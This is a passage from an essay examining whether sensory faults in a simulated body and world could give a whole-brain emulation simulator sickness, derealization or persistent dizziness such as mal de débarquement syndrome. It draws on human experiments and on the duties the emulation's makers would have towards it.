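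Average scores rose from 0.12 to 0.88 on the five depersonalization questions and from 0.19 to 0.60 on the twelve derealization questions. The procedure changed how people felt about their bodies more than how they felt about the world, as one would expect because it targeted the body. The study had no comparison group and did not measure how long the feelings lasted, and van Heugten-van der Kloet and colleagues admit that the visitors could guess its intended effect.

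The shoulder touch may be the most important detail for an emulation, because the experimenters matched touch to sight to strengthen the illusion that the person was somewhere else. Perfect timing evidently doesn't prevent the illusion if the signals indicate the same wrong location. A programming error that put the emulated woman's point of view half a metre behind her head might make her feel outside her body even if every picture arrived on time.

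### Is sensory conflict the cause?

If sensory conflict causes these feelings, faults in an emulation's senses could cause them too. There is some evidence that sensory conflict does cause them. As described earlier, healthy people briefly had feelings of unreality when warm or cool water stimulated one inner ear. *Trait dissociation is associated with dissociative experiences arising from disrupted multisensory integration*, by Moffatt, Roel Lesur and colleagues (2025), links dissociative experiences to a failure to combine the senses, and finds them associated with a person's general tendency to dissociate. The brain processes sight and touch at different speeds, so combining them is difficult even in a healthy body.

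The Bonn trial does not isolate the effect of sensory conflict, though. A player who walks through Skyrim in a headset sees movement that the inner ear does not register, but the headset also makes the game more vivid, blocks out the room and is less familiar to most people than a monitor. Symptoms also rose after play on a monitor, where conflict with the inner ear should be much weaker, so something else about half an hour of Skyrim must have contributed.

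People can dissociate without real or apparent movement. Leonard, Telch and Harrington (1999), in *Dissociations in the Laboratory*, had 78 students stare at a dot, watch and listen to pulses of light and sound, or spend time with very little to see or hear. The pulses had the strongest effect. Students who often dissociated in daily life reacted more strongly in all three conditions.

Nausea and feelings of unreality do not reliably occur together. At the start of an experiment in Oxford, the experimenter slowly turned each participant's chair from side to side, and every participant said this caused no nausea. A few minutes later, many of them felt disconnected from their bodies. This is weak evidence, because the turning was gentle and the experiment excluded anyone with a history of severe motion sickness. But it suggests that a lack of nausea does not rule out dissociation in an emulation.

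Gott and colleagues think that balance had little to do with the dissociation reported to them. Their headset was modern and ran at over 90 frames per second, so they suspect the cause was the novelty of virtual reality to people who had spent at most an hour in it before. Their reasoning about the headset is weak, since a high frame rate does not remove the conflict between a moving view and a still body. Novelty does fit the survey, in which newer users had more symptoms. It fits less well with the finding that longer sessions also went with more symptoms, because a session becomes less novel as it goes on.

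Absorption, being too caught up in something to notice one's surroundings, could explain that finding better. It could also explain why people at the monitor had symptoms, and why players in the headset, who rated the game as more realistic, had more. Absorption should matter less in an emulation's ordinary life. Washing up in a simulated kitchen is not usually absorbing, and if the woman became absorbed in something, the surroundings she stopped noticing would be simulated too.

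Another possibility is that the real world seems dull or odd by contrast when people return to it. *Body-technology interfaces*, a paper from 2026, discusses a proposed "virtual depersonalization disorder" in which people come to feel that their physical body is less real than the virtual one, and the physical world less vivid. It is not an established diagnosis, and nobody knows how common such cases are. Such a contrast would also explain why people who identified strongly with their virtual body had more symptoms in the survey, since they lose more when they take the headset off.

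If the symptoms players describe came only from the contrast between worlds, an emulation who never left her simulated world would avoid them, except at the start. On her first day, she would compare her new body and surroundings with the biological life she remembered. This would happen only once, but unlike a player, she would have to stay in the world that seemed wrong. Moving between simulated worlds of different quality could repeat the experience on a smaller scale.

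Her first day could also cause derealization for other reasons. Van Heugten-van der Kloet and colleagues cite estimates that between 31 and 66 percent of people have such symptoms during a traumatic event, and waking up as software might well be traumatic. They also cite experiments in which loss of sleep caused dissociation. If her makers left out sleep to save computing time, the world might seem foggy and distant to her, and they might wrongly blame the graphics.

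Experimenters could separate the effects of sensory conflict from those of contrast with a headset like the one Penner's group built, which shows its wearer live video of the real room. If they delayed the video by a tenth of a second for an hour, the wearer would experience sensory conflict without being absorbed in a virtual world, and she would return to the same room she had been watching. If the room then felt unreal to her, and much less so after a session without the delay, conflict would be the likely cause. None of the studies above ran this test.

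Even if sensory conflict is a cause, it may affect people's feelings about their bodies more than their feelings about the world. Aranda-Moreno and colleagues used a water test to stimulate the balance organs of people with phantom pain. The share who said their body felt strange fell from 81 percent before the test to 53 percent afterwards. The share who found their surroundings strange and unreal fell only from 38 to 31 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the share who felt separated from their surroundings fell clearly, from 44 to 16 percent, so the effect was not limited to feelings about the body.

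### A flat that is slightly wrong

A simulated world can also have visible errors, which might make it feel unreal. Drori, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2020), in *UnReal?*, built a realistic virtual flat with furniture and an animated cat, and changed one feature at a time. They made the picture grainy, tilted the flat to one side, stretched or narrowed it, or raised or lowered the viewer's eye level.

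In one experiment, 15 people looked at the flat for two seconds, saw a black screen for one second, and looked at the flat again for two seconds. One of the two views contained a change, and people said whether the views were the same or different. To find the smallest change each person could notice, the computer later made the change smaller if they had noticed it and 40 percent larger if they had missed it.

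In the other experiment, 15 different people stood in the flat for up to ten seconds looking for a teddy bear, then rated how real the flat had felt, from 0 to 100. They did this 200 times, and in 60 of those trials the flat was unchanged.

| Change | Smallest change noticed, on average | Rating with no change | Rating with the smallest change tested | Rating with the largest change tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
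| Eyes raised | 5% of height | 75 | 43 | 10 |
| Eyes lowered | 4% of height | 76 | 55 | 6 |
| Flat narrowed | 9% | 77 | 73 | 10 |
| Flat stretched | 12% | 79 | 33 | 14 |
| Flat tilted | 2.6 degrees | 77 | 71 | 44 |
| Picture made grainy | unclear | 79 | 23 | 10 |

The percentages for narrowing and stretching are correct only if the published figures are proportions of the flat's width. The published average for graininess is 0.01, but the lowest individual value is 0.03, so one of them must be a misprint.

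People could notice a change without finding the flat much less real. The smallest narrowing in the rating experiment was large enough for the average person to notice, yet it lowered ratings by only four points. A noticeable stretch lowered them by 46. This comparison is only approximate because different people took part in the two experiments.

Raising and lowering the eyes can be compared more fairly, since both changes used the same scale. People were about equally good at noticing them, but at the smallest size tested, raising the eyes reduced the ratings by 32 points, while lowering the eyes reduced them by 21. Drori and colleagues suggest that people know what a room looks like from lower down because they sit and lie in it, but seldom see one from above their own height. If so, the emulated woman might mind a body that was slightly too tall more than one that was slightly too short.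 The difference in ratings only just reached statistical significance with 15 people, so the result needs repeating.

Tilting the flat contradicts the balance organs most directly, because the otolith organs sense that the viewer is upright while the walls lean. Yet it reduced the ratings least, to 44 even at the largest tilt. The experimenters chose the range of sizes separately for each kind of change, so they may have chosen mild tilts. But a tilt just large enough for most people to notice also lowered the ratings less than a noticeable stretch did. Drori and colleagues suspect that some people compensated for the tilt by leaning their heads. The results give no evidence that faults which upset balance are also the ones that make a world look most unreal.

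When Drori and colleagues measured the same person's threshold for narrowing repeatedly, the variance was 0.003. That means a standard deviation of about 0.055, more than half the average threshold of 0.09. They describe the thresholds as very consistent for each person because the variance was only about 2.5 percent of the average threshold, but variance is in squared units, so this comparison understates the spread. The group averages are still useful, but one such test would give an emulation's makers only a rough idea of what that person would notice.

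It is also doubtful whether the ratings measured derealization. The participants practised on strongly altered rooms and then saw many more of them, so they may have used "unreal" to mean "altered". To someone with derealization, a room feels unreal even though nothing in it has changed. *Lifting the veil*, a 2025 study, suggests that people with derealization can judge the realness of a single image as well as anyone else, and that the brain may assess a single image and the whole experience separately. An emulated woman could therefore pass every error-detection test and still feel that her world was unreal.

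### Present in a world that seems unreal

Presence, the feeling of being in the virtual place, need not change when the sense of reality does. In BizarreVR, an experiment published by Simone Denzer and her colleagues in 2022, people entered a virtual world with bizarre events like those in dreams. The bizarreness changed how real the experience seemed, but people felt just as strongly that they were in the place. Similarly, a dreamer who realizes that she is dreaming usually still feels that she is in the dream's setting. Drori and colleagues did not measure presence, so their study cannot confirm the BizarreVR result.

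*Presence Is Reality* (2026) argues that presence and the sense of reality are continuous with each other. Researchers usually define presence as a feeling about virtual places and the sense of reality as an ability to tell real things from unreal ones, but they often use the terms interchangeably. According to the paper, both feelings depend on combining the senses, having a body and controlling it, and early brain scans suggest that both involve the same network of frontal and emotional areas. On this view, virtual reality is a good tool for studying disorders such as derealization.

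The dispute matters for emulations because headset researchers have measured presence far more often than derealization. They have found that people feel less present in a virtual room that sways with every head movement. If presence and derealization lie on one continuum, this finding is also evidence about derealization, and the delay in what the emulated woman sees becomes more worrying. If they are separate, the finding is little help in predicting whether her room would feel unreal.

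BizarreVR is evidence against treating the two feelings as the same thing, since one changed without the other. They could still share mechanisms. Hunger and nausea both depend on signals from the gut, yet one can change without the other. The type of fault may also matter. A bizarre event breaks the rules of the world but leaves the link between moving and seeing intact, while a delay breaks that link and may reduce presence for that reason. *Presence Is Reality* calls for experiments that compare the two feelings directly, and a good one would give the same people a bizarre world without delay and an ordinary world with delay.

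### Distortions that people miss

Some faults would go unnoticed, so they would not make a world seem unreal. Drori's thresholds of 4 to 12 percent lie between the two figures for length in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which are 3 percent for people paying attention and 20 percent for people who are not. Drori's participants were looking for changes, but they had to compare whole rooms across a second of darkness, which is probably harder than judging one object. Every pair of rooms contained a change, so a participant who guessed "different" was always right and would have seemed more sensitive than she was.

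Changes that happen out of sight are even harder to notice. Gott and colleagues built a virtual café where participants worked as waiters while the experimenters gradually made it stranger. Clocks ran backwards, customers stared at the participants or turned into mannequins, and gravity failed. The experimenters made each change while the participant was looking elsewhere, so participants saw only the result, much as in a dream.

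A simulated world could save computing power in the same way, by drawing things less precisely when the emulated woman is not looking at them. The figures above suggest that she would often miss the difference, but they come from short visits to unfamiliar rooms. Someone who had lived in a flat for a year might notice at once that a shelf had become 5 percent shorter, particularly if she was used to reaching for it. But if the shelf had always been slightly too short, she would be used to that length.

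A distortion that people don't notice by looking can still affect balance, and its percentage alone does not show whether it will. If the software stretches the room by 12 percent, the room is slightly wider. When the emulated woman turns her head at 50 degrees a second, the view still moves at 50 degrees a second in the other direction, as her brain expects from her inner ear's signals. But if the software magnifies the picture by 12 percent, the view moves at about 56 degrees a second while her eyes turn at 50. The image slips across her retinas at 6 degrees a second, fast enough for the room to seem to move. The two faults might look much the same in a still image.

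### Why an explanation helps with some glitches

Drori and colleagues start from the idea that the brain predicts what it will perceive and treats a large prediction error as a sign that something is not real. In their example, a person sees a pink elephant. The brain can explain the error by assuming that the elephant is ordinary and the person is wearing pink glasses, or it can revise its model of the world to include pink elephants.

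One can measure how surprising an event is by its improbability under a person's model of the world:

surprise = −log₂ P(event)

Suppose a cup vanishes from the emulated woman's table. If she believes she is in an ordinary kitchen, she might put the probability of this at one in a billion in any given minute, which is about 30 bits of surprise. If she knows that the software loses an object about once a day, the probability is about one in a thousand for each waking minute, and the surprise falls to about 10 bits. The example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates how a good explanation can make an impossible event merely annoying. A message that said "object lost, restoring it now" might reduce the surprise further.

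Knowing the cause helps much less with balance. The men in the rotating room knew it was rotating and still vomited for days. Warning people beforehand did not prevent sickness on the virtual fairground ride either. The neurons that compare expected with actual head movement seem to learn from repeated movements, and being told about a fault does not replace that practice.

A software error in gravity could cause either an impossible event or a sensory conflict, depending on what it affects. If it affects the cups in the emulated woman's kitchen, they float off the table, and she sees this, knows what has happened and waits for someone to fix it. If the error is in the program that computes her otolith signals, the cups stay where they are, but every tilt of her head feels wrong. She may get sick as astronauts do, and explaining the error to her will not stop the sickness. The participants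 in Gott's café kept their normal weight when gravity failed around them, so their experience resembled only the first case.

Small faults may be harder for the emulated woman to explain than a large one such as a vanished cup, which she could at least report. Drori and colleagues compare barely noticeable changes to derealization, in which people feel that something is wrong but cannot say what. Their data only slightly support the comparison. The smallest tilt they tested was below the average threshold for noticing one, and it reduced the rating by about six points, which may be due to chance.

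Frequent glitches might also make her keep checking whether she could trust her surroundings. Gott's participants had to ask themselves whether they were dreaming, and did so about eight times a day. Some found it calming, but one called it a "self-induced existential crisis" and another described "deliberate paranoia". They could conclude each time that they were awake in the real world, whereas the emulated woman would have to conclude that her kitchen was software. No study has tested whether people can get used to that conclusion.

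## Mal de débarquement and persistent dizziness: when symptoms outlast their cause

An engineer can fix a missing cup on the emulated woman's table by putting it back, but repairing a fault in her balance signals might not end her symptoms, because her brain would have been adapting to the fault all along. The men at Pensacola lost their adaptation to the rotating room within two days of leaving it, though a few people still feel a ship's rocking years after they disembark.

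### Rocking on dry land

Most sailors have experienced a mild version of mal de débarquement. *Readaptation of the Vestibulo-Ocular Reflex Relieves the Mal De Debarquement Syndrome* (Dai, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 236 sailors, 73 percent of whom had felt themselves sway or rock after coming ashore. The sensation lasted 2.6 hours on average and a day at most.

Dai's group treated 24 people, 21 of them women, in whom the feeling had not gone away. Doctors call this mal de débarquement syndrome, from the French for "sickness of disembarking". It had begun after travel on water in 21 patients, after a flight in two, and after a motion simulator ride in one. Just over half had been ill for six months or less, but one 46-year-old woman had been ill for twelve years.

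The patients sat with their eyes closed and moved a forearm in time with the rocking they felt, which averaged about one cycle every five seconds (0.2 Hz), close to the roll of a ship. Many of them visibly rocked. On a balance board, 11 patients moved back and forth about twice as much as healthy people. Their inner ears were normal on standard tests. The rocking feeling eased when they rode in a car or went back on the water, and returned when the ride ended.

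*Mal de débarquement syndrome diagnostic criteria* (Cha, Baloh and colleagues, 2020) sets out the Bárány Society's definition. The patient feels rocking, bobbing or swaying for most of the day, starting within 48 hours after a journey or other passive motion ends. The feeling lasts more than 48 hours, eases temporarily when passive motion resumes, and is not better explained by another diagnosis. Doctors call it persistent after a month. Nausea is not among the criteria, though some patients have it early on before it usually fades. Unlike motion sickness, which builds up during a journey, this syndrome starts afterwards.

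Nobody knows how many travellers get mal de débarquement. One specialist clinic diagnosed it in 1.3 percent of its patients over five years, and doctors elsewhere often misdiagnose it. Men and women have the brief form about equally often, but women make up 75 to 100 percent of those with the lasting form, which most often starts in their forties. Many patients were under physical or psychological stress during the trip, and hormones may also contribute.

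Dai, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment of the Mal de Debarquement Syndrome*, followed 141 patients. About half had anxiety and "brain fog", more than a third were depressed, and many could no longer work.

### Why the brain might keep rocking

When the men in the rotating room tilted their heads sideways, their semicircular canals signalled a forward tumble that was not happening. Dai and colleagues think a ship has a similar but much weaker effect. It rolls from side to side and also turns a little as waves push it off course and the crew bring it back. Each roll during a turn produces a faint false sensation of nodding, which the passenger's brain learns to cancel. The brain keeps making this correction on land, where it is no longer needed, so the slight tilt of the head at every step feels like a pull forwards or backwards.

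The effect must be very weak. The formula used for the rotating room gives a false nod of 2 × sin 10°, or about 0.35 degrees a second, for a ship that turns at 2 degrees a second and rolls by 10 degrees. The room produced a false nod of 42 degrees a second. But a ship that rolls every five seconds rolls about 120,000 times in a week, so the passenger gets far more practice than someone in the room.

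The group thinks the change occurs in velocity storage, the brain network that prolongs signals from the semicircular canals. In an earlier experiment, they rolled monkeys from side to side for hours while rotating them in darkness. Afterwards, tilting the monkeys sideways also made their eyes drift up or down, but only in monkeys with strong velocity storage. Seven of 16 patients had the same abnormal eye movements. The camera recorded none in the other nine, but it could not detect drifts slower than 2 degrees a second.

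Two further findings suggest that the balance system is involved. People without working inner ears stood at least as steadily after a sea voyage as before it, according to the 2017 article. *Dedication to Mingjia Dai, Ph.D. for Discovery of the First Successful Treatment* mentions an experiment in which a platform that slowly pitched, turned and rolled produced the syndrome's signs and symptoms.

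A wrong correction for head tilts does not explain why patients feel rocking while they sit still. Dai and colleagues suggest that they feel it because the two sides of the brainstem pass activity back and forth every five seconds, but they don't know what drives the rhythm. *Vestibular Contributions to Health and Disease, Volume II* describes two related ideas. One is that loops between the brainstem and the cerebellum generate a rhythm to cancel the ship's motion and then cannot stop. The other, based on brain scans, is that brain areas involved in emotion have become oversensitive.

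Conflict theory partly explains why patients feel relief when they move again. If the brain expects a rocking motion ŝ(t) while the ground is still, the conflict s(t) − ŝ(t) is as large as the expected rocking. Back on a ship, the real motion can match the expected motion, but only if the two stay in time. If they were exactly out of step, the conflict would double. Cars do not rock like ships, and Dai's group says it cannot explain why patients also feel relief in cars.

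If this account is right, the patient's conflict has outlasted the voyage, but it is unclear why the expectation doesn't fade. Each day on land should correct it, as it did for the men from the rotating room. Astronauts also adapt to a strange environment, often for much longer than a cruise, yet Cha and colleagues say persistent rocking is not typical after space flight.

The longer patients have been ill, the less likely they are to recover without treatment. Cha and colleagues describe the decline as exponential, which has an odd consequence. Suppose the monthly rate of recovery starts at h₀ and falls as e^(−t/k). The share still ill after t months is then

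S(t) = exp[−h₀k(1 − e^(−t/k))]

which never falls below e^(−h₀k). With invented values of 0.2 for h₀ and 12 months for k, 22 percent would still be ill after one year, 10 percent after three, and 9 percent for life. At a constant rate of 0.2, fewer than one in a thousand would be ill after three years. The falling rate need not mean that the illness becomes more fixed in each patient, though. It would also fall if people who recover easily did so early and left the others behind.

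### Treatment with moving stripes

Dai's treatment tries to teach the brain the opposite correction. The patient sits in a round booth while stripes move sideways across the wall at 10 degrees a second. An examiner tips the patient's head 20 degrees towards each shoulder in time with the rocking she feels. When her head is tilted, part of the stripes' motion runs up or down relative to her face, at 10 × sin 20°, or about 3.4 degrees a second. The drift in the article's example of the abnormal eye movements reached about 4 degrees a second, so the stripes oppose it at a similar speed. Each session lasted three to five minutes, and patients had up to eight a day for at most five days.

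In the 2014 series, 17 of the 24 patients recovered or became much better for at least four months. Their average severity fell from 6.8 to 0.7 on a ten-point scale. Six others improved and then relapsed, four after a long drive home, one after a flight and one after working at a large computer screen, and one patient did not respond. The two people who had been ill longest, for eight and twelve years, were among the seven without lasting benefit.

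The larger follow-up was less encouraging. Of 120 patients whose illness had started after a journey or similar trigger, 78 percent had improved by more than half at the end of the treatment week. Two weeks later, with most of them back home, only 42 percent were still that much better. After a year the figure was just over 50 percent, and 27 percent had no symptoms. In the long run, 62 percent of people who had been ill for a year or less did well, compared with 30 percent of those who had been ill for more than three years.

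This study had no control group. Nine of the 120 patients had not improved at first but were much better a year later, so some people probably recover whether or not the treatment works.

Not all the symptoms faded together.

| Symptom | Before treatment | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Rocking | 80% | 42% |
| Swaying | 73% | 44% |
| Depression | 38% | 23% |
| Anxiety | 49% | 41% |
| Fatigue | 62% | 54% |
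| Brain fog | 53% | 49% |
| Unsteadiness in crowds | 51% | 60% |

Dai and colleagues believe that the constant rocking sensation causes the fatigue, brain fog and anxiety. If so, these symptoms should fade when the rocking does. The table combines people who recovered with people who did not, so it cannot confirm or rule out this explanation, but the small fall in brain fog suggests that the fog may be partly independent of the rocking.

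Mucci, Perkisas and colleagues (2018), in *Sham-Controlled Study of Optokinetic Stimuli as Treatment for Mal de Debarquement Syndrome*, tested whether the procedure works only because patients expect it to. Before the real treatment, 11 of their 25 patients had two days of a sham in which the examiner tipped their heads while the stripes stood still. The sham changed neither their balance nor their symptoms. After five days with moving stripes, 48 percent of all 25 patients stood more steadily. This is useful evidence against a placebo effect, but the test was weak because the sham was shorter and always came first.

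Mucci and colleagues' results also raise a doubt about the theory. To simplify the procedure, they moved the stripes in both directions for every patient. On Dai's account, one direction should undo the faulty correction and the other should strengthen it. About half the patients still improved, so the treatment may work in some less specific way, perhaps by weakening velocity storage. *Symptom reduction in mal de débarquement syndrome* describes a trial that randomly assigned 43 patients to either the older treatment or slow rotation with conflicting pictures, which was meant to weaken the storage.

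### Persistent postural-perceptual dizziness

A second condition, persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (PPPD), can follow almost any severe upset to balance, with or without a journey. *Diagnostic criteria for persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (PPPD)* (Staab, Eckhardt-Henn and colleagues, 2017) defines it as dizziness, unsteadiness or a non-spinning sense of motion on most days for at least three months. The symptoms get worse with standing, moving and looking at busy or moving scenes, and must cause distress or interfere with daily life. Inner-ear and related brain disorders trigger 25 to 30 percent of cases, and migraine with vertigo another 15 to 20 percent. Panic attacks, long-term anxiety and injuries to the head or neck account for most of the rest.

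Once the condition develops, it continues without the original trigger. *The German Revised version of the Niigata PPPD Questionnaire (NPQ-R)* estimates that 15 to 20 percent of patients with balance complaints have it.

| | Mal de débarquement syndrome | Persistent postural-perceptual dizziness |
|---|---|---|
| Main feeling | Rocking, bobbing or swaying | Dizziness, unsteadiness or swaying |
| Usual trigger | Hours of passive motion | Illness, injury or distress that upsets balance |
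| Riding in a vehicle | Eases it | Makes it worse |
| Busy or moving scenes | Can make it worse | Make it worse |
| Standing upright | Makes it worse | Makes it worse |

Doctors cannot always tell the two conditions apart so clearly. According to *What's in a Name?*, most patients with persistent postural-perceptual dizziness also say they have no symptoms while driving.

The condition seems to develop from a sensible reaction. *Reduced cortical folding in multi-modal vestibular regions in persistent postural perceptual dizziness* describes how people with sudden vertigo stiffen their bodies and take shorter steps, as healthy people do at a height. They also rely more on their eyes. This helps while the inner ear is unreliable, but some people keep doing it after the danger has passed.

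A simple sum illustrates why that would make them dizzy. Suppose the brain estimates its own motion as

w × (what the eyes signal) + (1 − w) × (what the inner ear signals)

where w is the weight it gives to vision. A woman stands still while a crowd streams past at 10 degrees a second. Her inner ear signals 0. With w at 0.2, she feels a motion of 2 degrees a second, which she may not notice. If an illness has taught her brain to use 0.7, she feels 7. These numbers are invented, but they fit the complaints about supermarkets and traffic. In a quiet room, her eyes and inner ear agree, so nothing there would teach her brain to lower the weight again. If she avoids busy places because they make her dizzy, she also gets less practice in them.

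Anxiety before the illness makes the condition more likely, according to *Persistent Postural-Perceptual Dizziness (PPPD) from Brain Imaging to Behaviour and Perception*. But Staab and colleagues do not class the condition as a psychiatric disorder, and patients can have it without being anxious. They mention an older theory by Brandt and Dieterich that links anxiety to sensory conflict. Even in ordinary walking, movements never go exactly as planned, and most people do not notice the small differences. Anxious people may notice them and stiffen in response. Someone who monitored her balance this closely could find fault with a simulated body that seemed perfect to everyone else.

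Persistent dizziness overlaps with derealization partly because patients describe the two in similar words. Dizzy patients report a cloudy or fuzzy head and a poor sense of where they are, much like the "foggy" world of derealization. Toupet and colleagues count depersonalization and derealization among the psychological effects of long-lasting vertigo. Persistent dizziness should get worse when a person stands up or watches a crowd. If the emulated woman's room felt just as unreal when she lay down with her eyes closed and thought about it, a balance problem would be a less likely explanation.

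### Has virtual reality caused either condition?

No well-documented case of either condition has begun with a virtual-reality headset. In 2020, Cha and colleagues wrote that they knew of no clear report of persistent rocking after virtual reality, and they traced earlier claims to a study in which people felt dizzy for less than 25 minutes after a game. Cleveland Clinic's patient advice nevertheless lists virtual reality goggles among the less common triggers of mal de débarquement syndrome, without describing a case. Staab and colleagues do not mention virtual reality among the triggers of persistent postural-perceptual dizziness.

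A few cases come close. One patient in Dai's first series fell ill after using a motion simulator, but that machine moves the whole body. In the second series, at most four of the 120 patients blamed video games, rafting or scuba diving. The article does not report how many of them had played games or on what kind of screen.

Doctors even use headsets as a treatment. *Virtual reality application matches the most established treatment for Mal de Debarquement* compares Dai's booth with moving stripes shown in a headset. At follow-up, a fifth of the patients in each group had improved by about 90 percent. Judging by the percentages, each group had only 15 patients, so a fifth is three people. In *Effect of vestibular exercise and optokinetic stimulation using virtual reality*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2021) had patients with persistent postural-perceptual dizziness do balance exercises in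 a headset for 20 minutes a week.

This is some reassurance for people who play for half an hour. We can infer little from it about the emulated woman, because the journeys that cause mal de débarquement syndrome usually last hours or days, and few people spend that long moving through a virtual world. Volunteers have spent a working week in a headset, but they mostly looked at a stationary screen.

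### What a temporary fault could leave behind

A picture that is always a tenth of a second late seems an unlikely cause of mal de débarquement syndrome, because the delay has no rhythm of its own and matters only when the woman moves her head. A numerical error that made the direction of gravity swing slightly every five seconds would be much more like the motion of a ship. If the error lasted a week, and she was one of the susceptible few, she might still feel the floor rock after an engineer had fixed it.

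Her makers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the repair had failed, and keep looking for an error in a body that now worked perfectly. If they put the old software back, she would probably feel better, as patients do on a boat, which would seem to confirm that the new version was at fault. Comparing the simulated inner ear's signals with the movements of her head would show that the remaining problem was in her brain.

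Doctors call mal de débarquement and persistent dizziness "functional", meaning that an organ works differently although its structure is intact. Patients' routine brain scans are normal, but research scans have found changes in how distant brain areas work together. In an emulation, the difference would presumably lie in the strengths of many connections, all within their normal range, and not in damaged cells.

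Persistent postural-perceptual dizziness could follow a wider variety of faults, because it needs only a bad enough fright or loss of balance. If the emulated woman's inner ear failed for an afternoon, she might come to rely on her eyes for balance and never fully stop. She would also have good reason to stay watchful, since her body had failed without warning and might again.

Persistent symptoms affect a minority, but the human figures cannot show how large that minority would be among emulations. Clinics count the patients who come to them but not the travellers who stay well, so their figures do not give the rate among all travellers. Clinics also do not know how an emulation's risk would compare with a traveller's.

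### Many copies of one susceptible person

If the makers ran a thousand copies of one woman, the average risk might not change, but the cases would no longer be spread evenly. Suppose a fault leaves one person in a hundred with lasting symptoms. The table compares a thousand different people with a thousand copies of someone chosen at random.

| Who experiences the fault | Chance that nobody has lasting symptoms | Number affected otherwise |
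|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different people | 0.004% | About 10 |
| 1,000 copies, if 2% of people are susceptible and half of those fall ill | 98% | About 500 |
| 1,000 copies, if 1% of people are susceptible and all of those fall ill | 99% | All 1,000 |

Each row averages ten cases in the long run. A few cases are almost certain among different people, and these would warn the makers. If the makers ran copies instead, they would most likely see no cases and might conclude that the fault was harmless, until they ran the same software for someone else.

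The more the risk depends on the person, the more alike the copies' outcomes would be. Far more women than men develop the syndrome, and it is linked with earlier anxiety, which suggests that some of the risk is personal. About a fifth of Dai's patients had also had it more than once, although one episode might make the next more likely. But stress during the journey seems to matter too, and one copy might have a much more stressful week than another.

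Copies would at first share even some of these temporary risks. Every copy would start with the same worries and, if the makers simulated hormones, at the same point in the menstrual cycle. If the copies also received exactly the same signals and the software had no randomness, they would all fall ill or all stay well.

The original woman's medical history would help only a little. If she had once felt a rocking sensation for a month after a cruise, the emulation's makers would know to be careful, but they would have no evidence either way if she had never spent more than an hour on a boat.

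## What the makers of an emulation would owe it, and what they could change

The emulation's makers would have to choose a body and a world for her without knowing how susceptible she was to simulator sickness. Sandberg and Bostrom described an adequate world, which only has to let her function well enough for her makers to judge whether the emulation works, and a convincing world, which she could hardly tell from reality. They thought that game engines or a virtual world like Second Life might be adequate, even with only sight and sound. A convincing world might be necessary only for her long-term well-being.

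### Dull worlds and sickening ones

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that a human might adapt to a merely adequate virtual world but would probably find it confining or short of things to sense. In a later talk about emulated laboratory animals, reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg said that worlds like Second Life might prove too boring for the animals, and that researchers would then have to build better ones.

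Boredom and sickness have different causes, however. A bare grey room with one chair would be dull, but if the picture, the balance signal and the pressure of the chair agreed and arrived together, the emulated woman would be as comfortable there as in any other bare room. A detailed virtual city could fascinate her and still make her sick if the picture ran a tenth of a second late. The detail might even make the sickness worse, because a detailed scene takes longer to draw, which delays the picture unless brain and world run in lockstep, and because detail streaming past strengthens the illusion of motion, as it probably did in the Navy's helicopter simulators.

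A world with only sight and sound could be even worse. Unless the body software supplied a balance signal, she would see the room turn whenever she moved her head while her inner ear registered nothing. A short stay would be enough to make her ill, since the Navy's hover trainer usually made people ill within ten minutes. Her senses therefore have to agree from the first test run, even if the scenery isn't finished until she moves in permanently.

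Meeting either standard would take little computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a convincing world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, and simulating a body with about 600 muscles would take around a hundred trillion. Together that is a thousandth or less of their estimate for a brain of spiking neurons. Calibration would probably take the most effort.

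Sandberg expects simulated bodies to need far less detail than brains. He told Gizmodo that nobody needs a perfect model of muscle nutrition or of every inch of intestine, and that the spleen can probably be left out. He seems to be right about the sense of balance. But he also said that a body without momentum would probably move too quickly to control, and that fear would feel different without the flutter in the stomach. He warned that a simulated body can behave well and still lack the right "feel".

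Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulations. In his chapter summaries, he expects them to spend their leisure in virtual worlds of spectacular comfort and says they need not suffer pain or sickness. He also considers delay. An emulation whose virtual body travels too far from the computer running its brain must accept reacting late to what happens around it, and two emulations running at a thousand times human speed can meet comfortably only within about 15 kilometres of each other. These remarks come close to simulator sickness but do not discuss it.

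Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to cover 15 kilometres and back. To an emulation running at a thousand times normal speed, that feels like a tenth of a second, the same delay as in the emulated woman's picture. This would hardly disturb a conversation, but it could well make her sick if the distant computer also drew the room each time she turned her head. Hanson's summary treats delay only as an inconvenience, so the evidence for expecting sickness has to come from the experiments with people and animals.

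### Sandberg's precaution

In 2014 Sandberg published an article on what researchers may do to emulations. Since nobody can test whether software suffers, he proposed that researchers "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he asks whether pinching a simulated rat's tail is as bad as pinching a real rat's. He would treat the two alike unless there is evidence against it, such as electrical activity in the simulation that looks nothing like a living rat's.

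To apply the precaution to simulator sickness, the emulated woman's makers would have to give her a way to stop, such as a command that pauses her and calls an engineer. Volunteers in headset experiments could stop whenever they liked, and some did, but she has no headset to take off. Her makers would also owe her a warning beforehand and someone to check on her afterwards, as the Navy's pilots had.

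The obvious objection is that she may feel nothing. Suppose her makers put the chance that emulations feel anything at 10 percent, and a fault would give a thousand copies three days of nausea each. The expected harm is 0.1 × 1,000 × 3, or 300 days of nausea, which is surely worth an engineer's afternoon. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million would expect about four minutes of nausea and may decide to leave the fault alone. Nobody knows how to settle which figure is right. Both results are also averages, and presumably either all the copies would feel the nausea or none would. Still, the precaution seems sound when a repair takes little work, because a small chance that she feels something is then enough to justify it. This reasoning is less useful when a remedy takes a lot of work or could itself harm her.

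Sandberg's best-known remedy is the virtual painkiller, which would leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as also suggesting that researchers might omit an animal's pain systems altogether. The painkiller is attractive for a rat with a pinched tail, because the body software creates the pain signal and can stop doing so without changing anything else the rat senses.

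Nausea from sensory conflict can't be prevented by removing a single signal, as the pain of a pinch can. The balance signal and every detail of the delayed picture may be correct, but the brain detects that the two don't match. Cutting off either input would create another mismatch with what a healthy brain expects. Anything that works like a painkiller for nausea would therefore have to act inside the emulated brain, which is a more serious intervention than leaving out a pinch.

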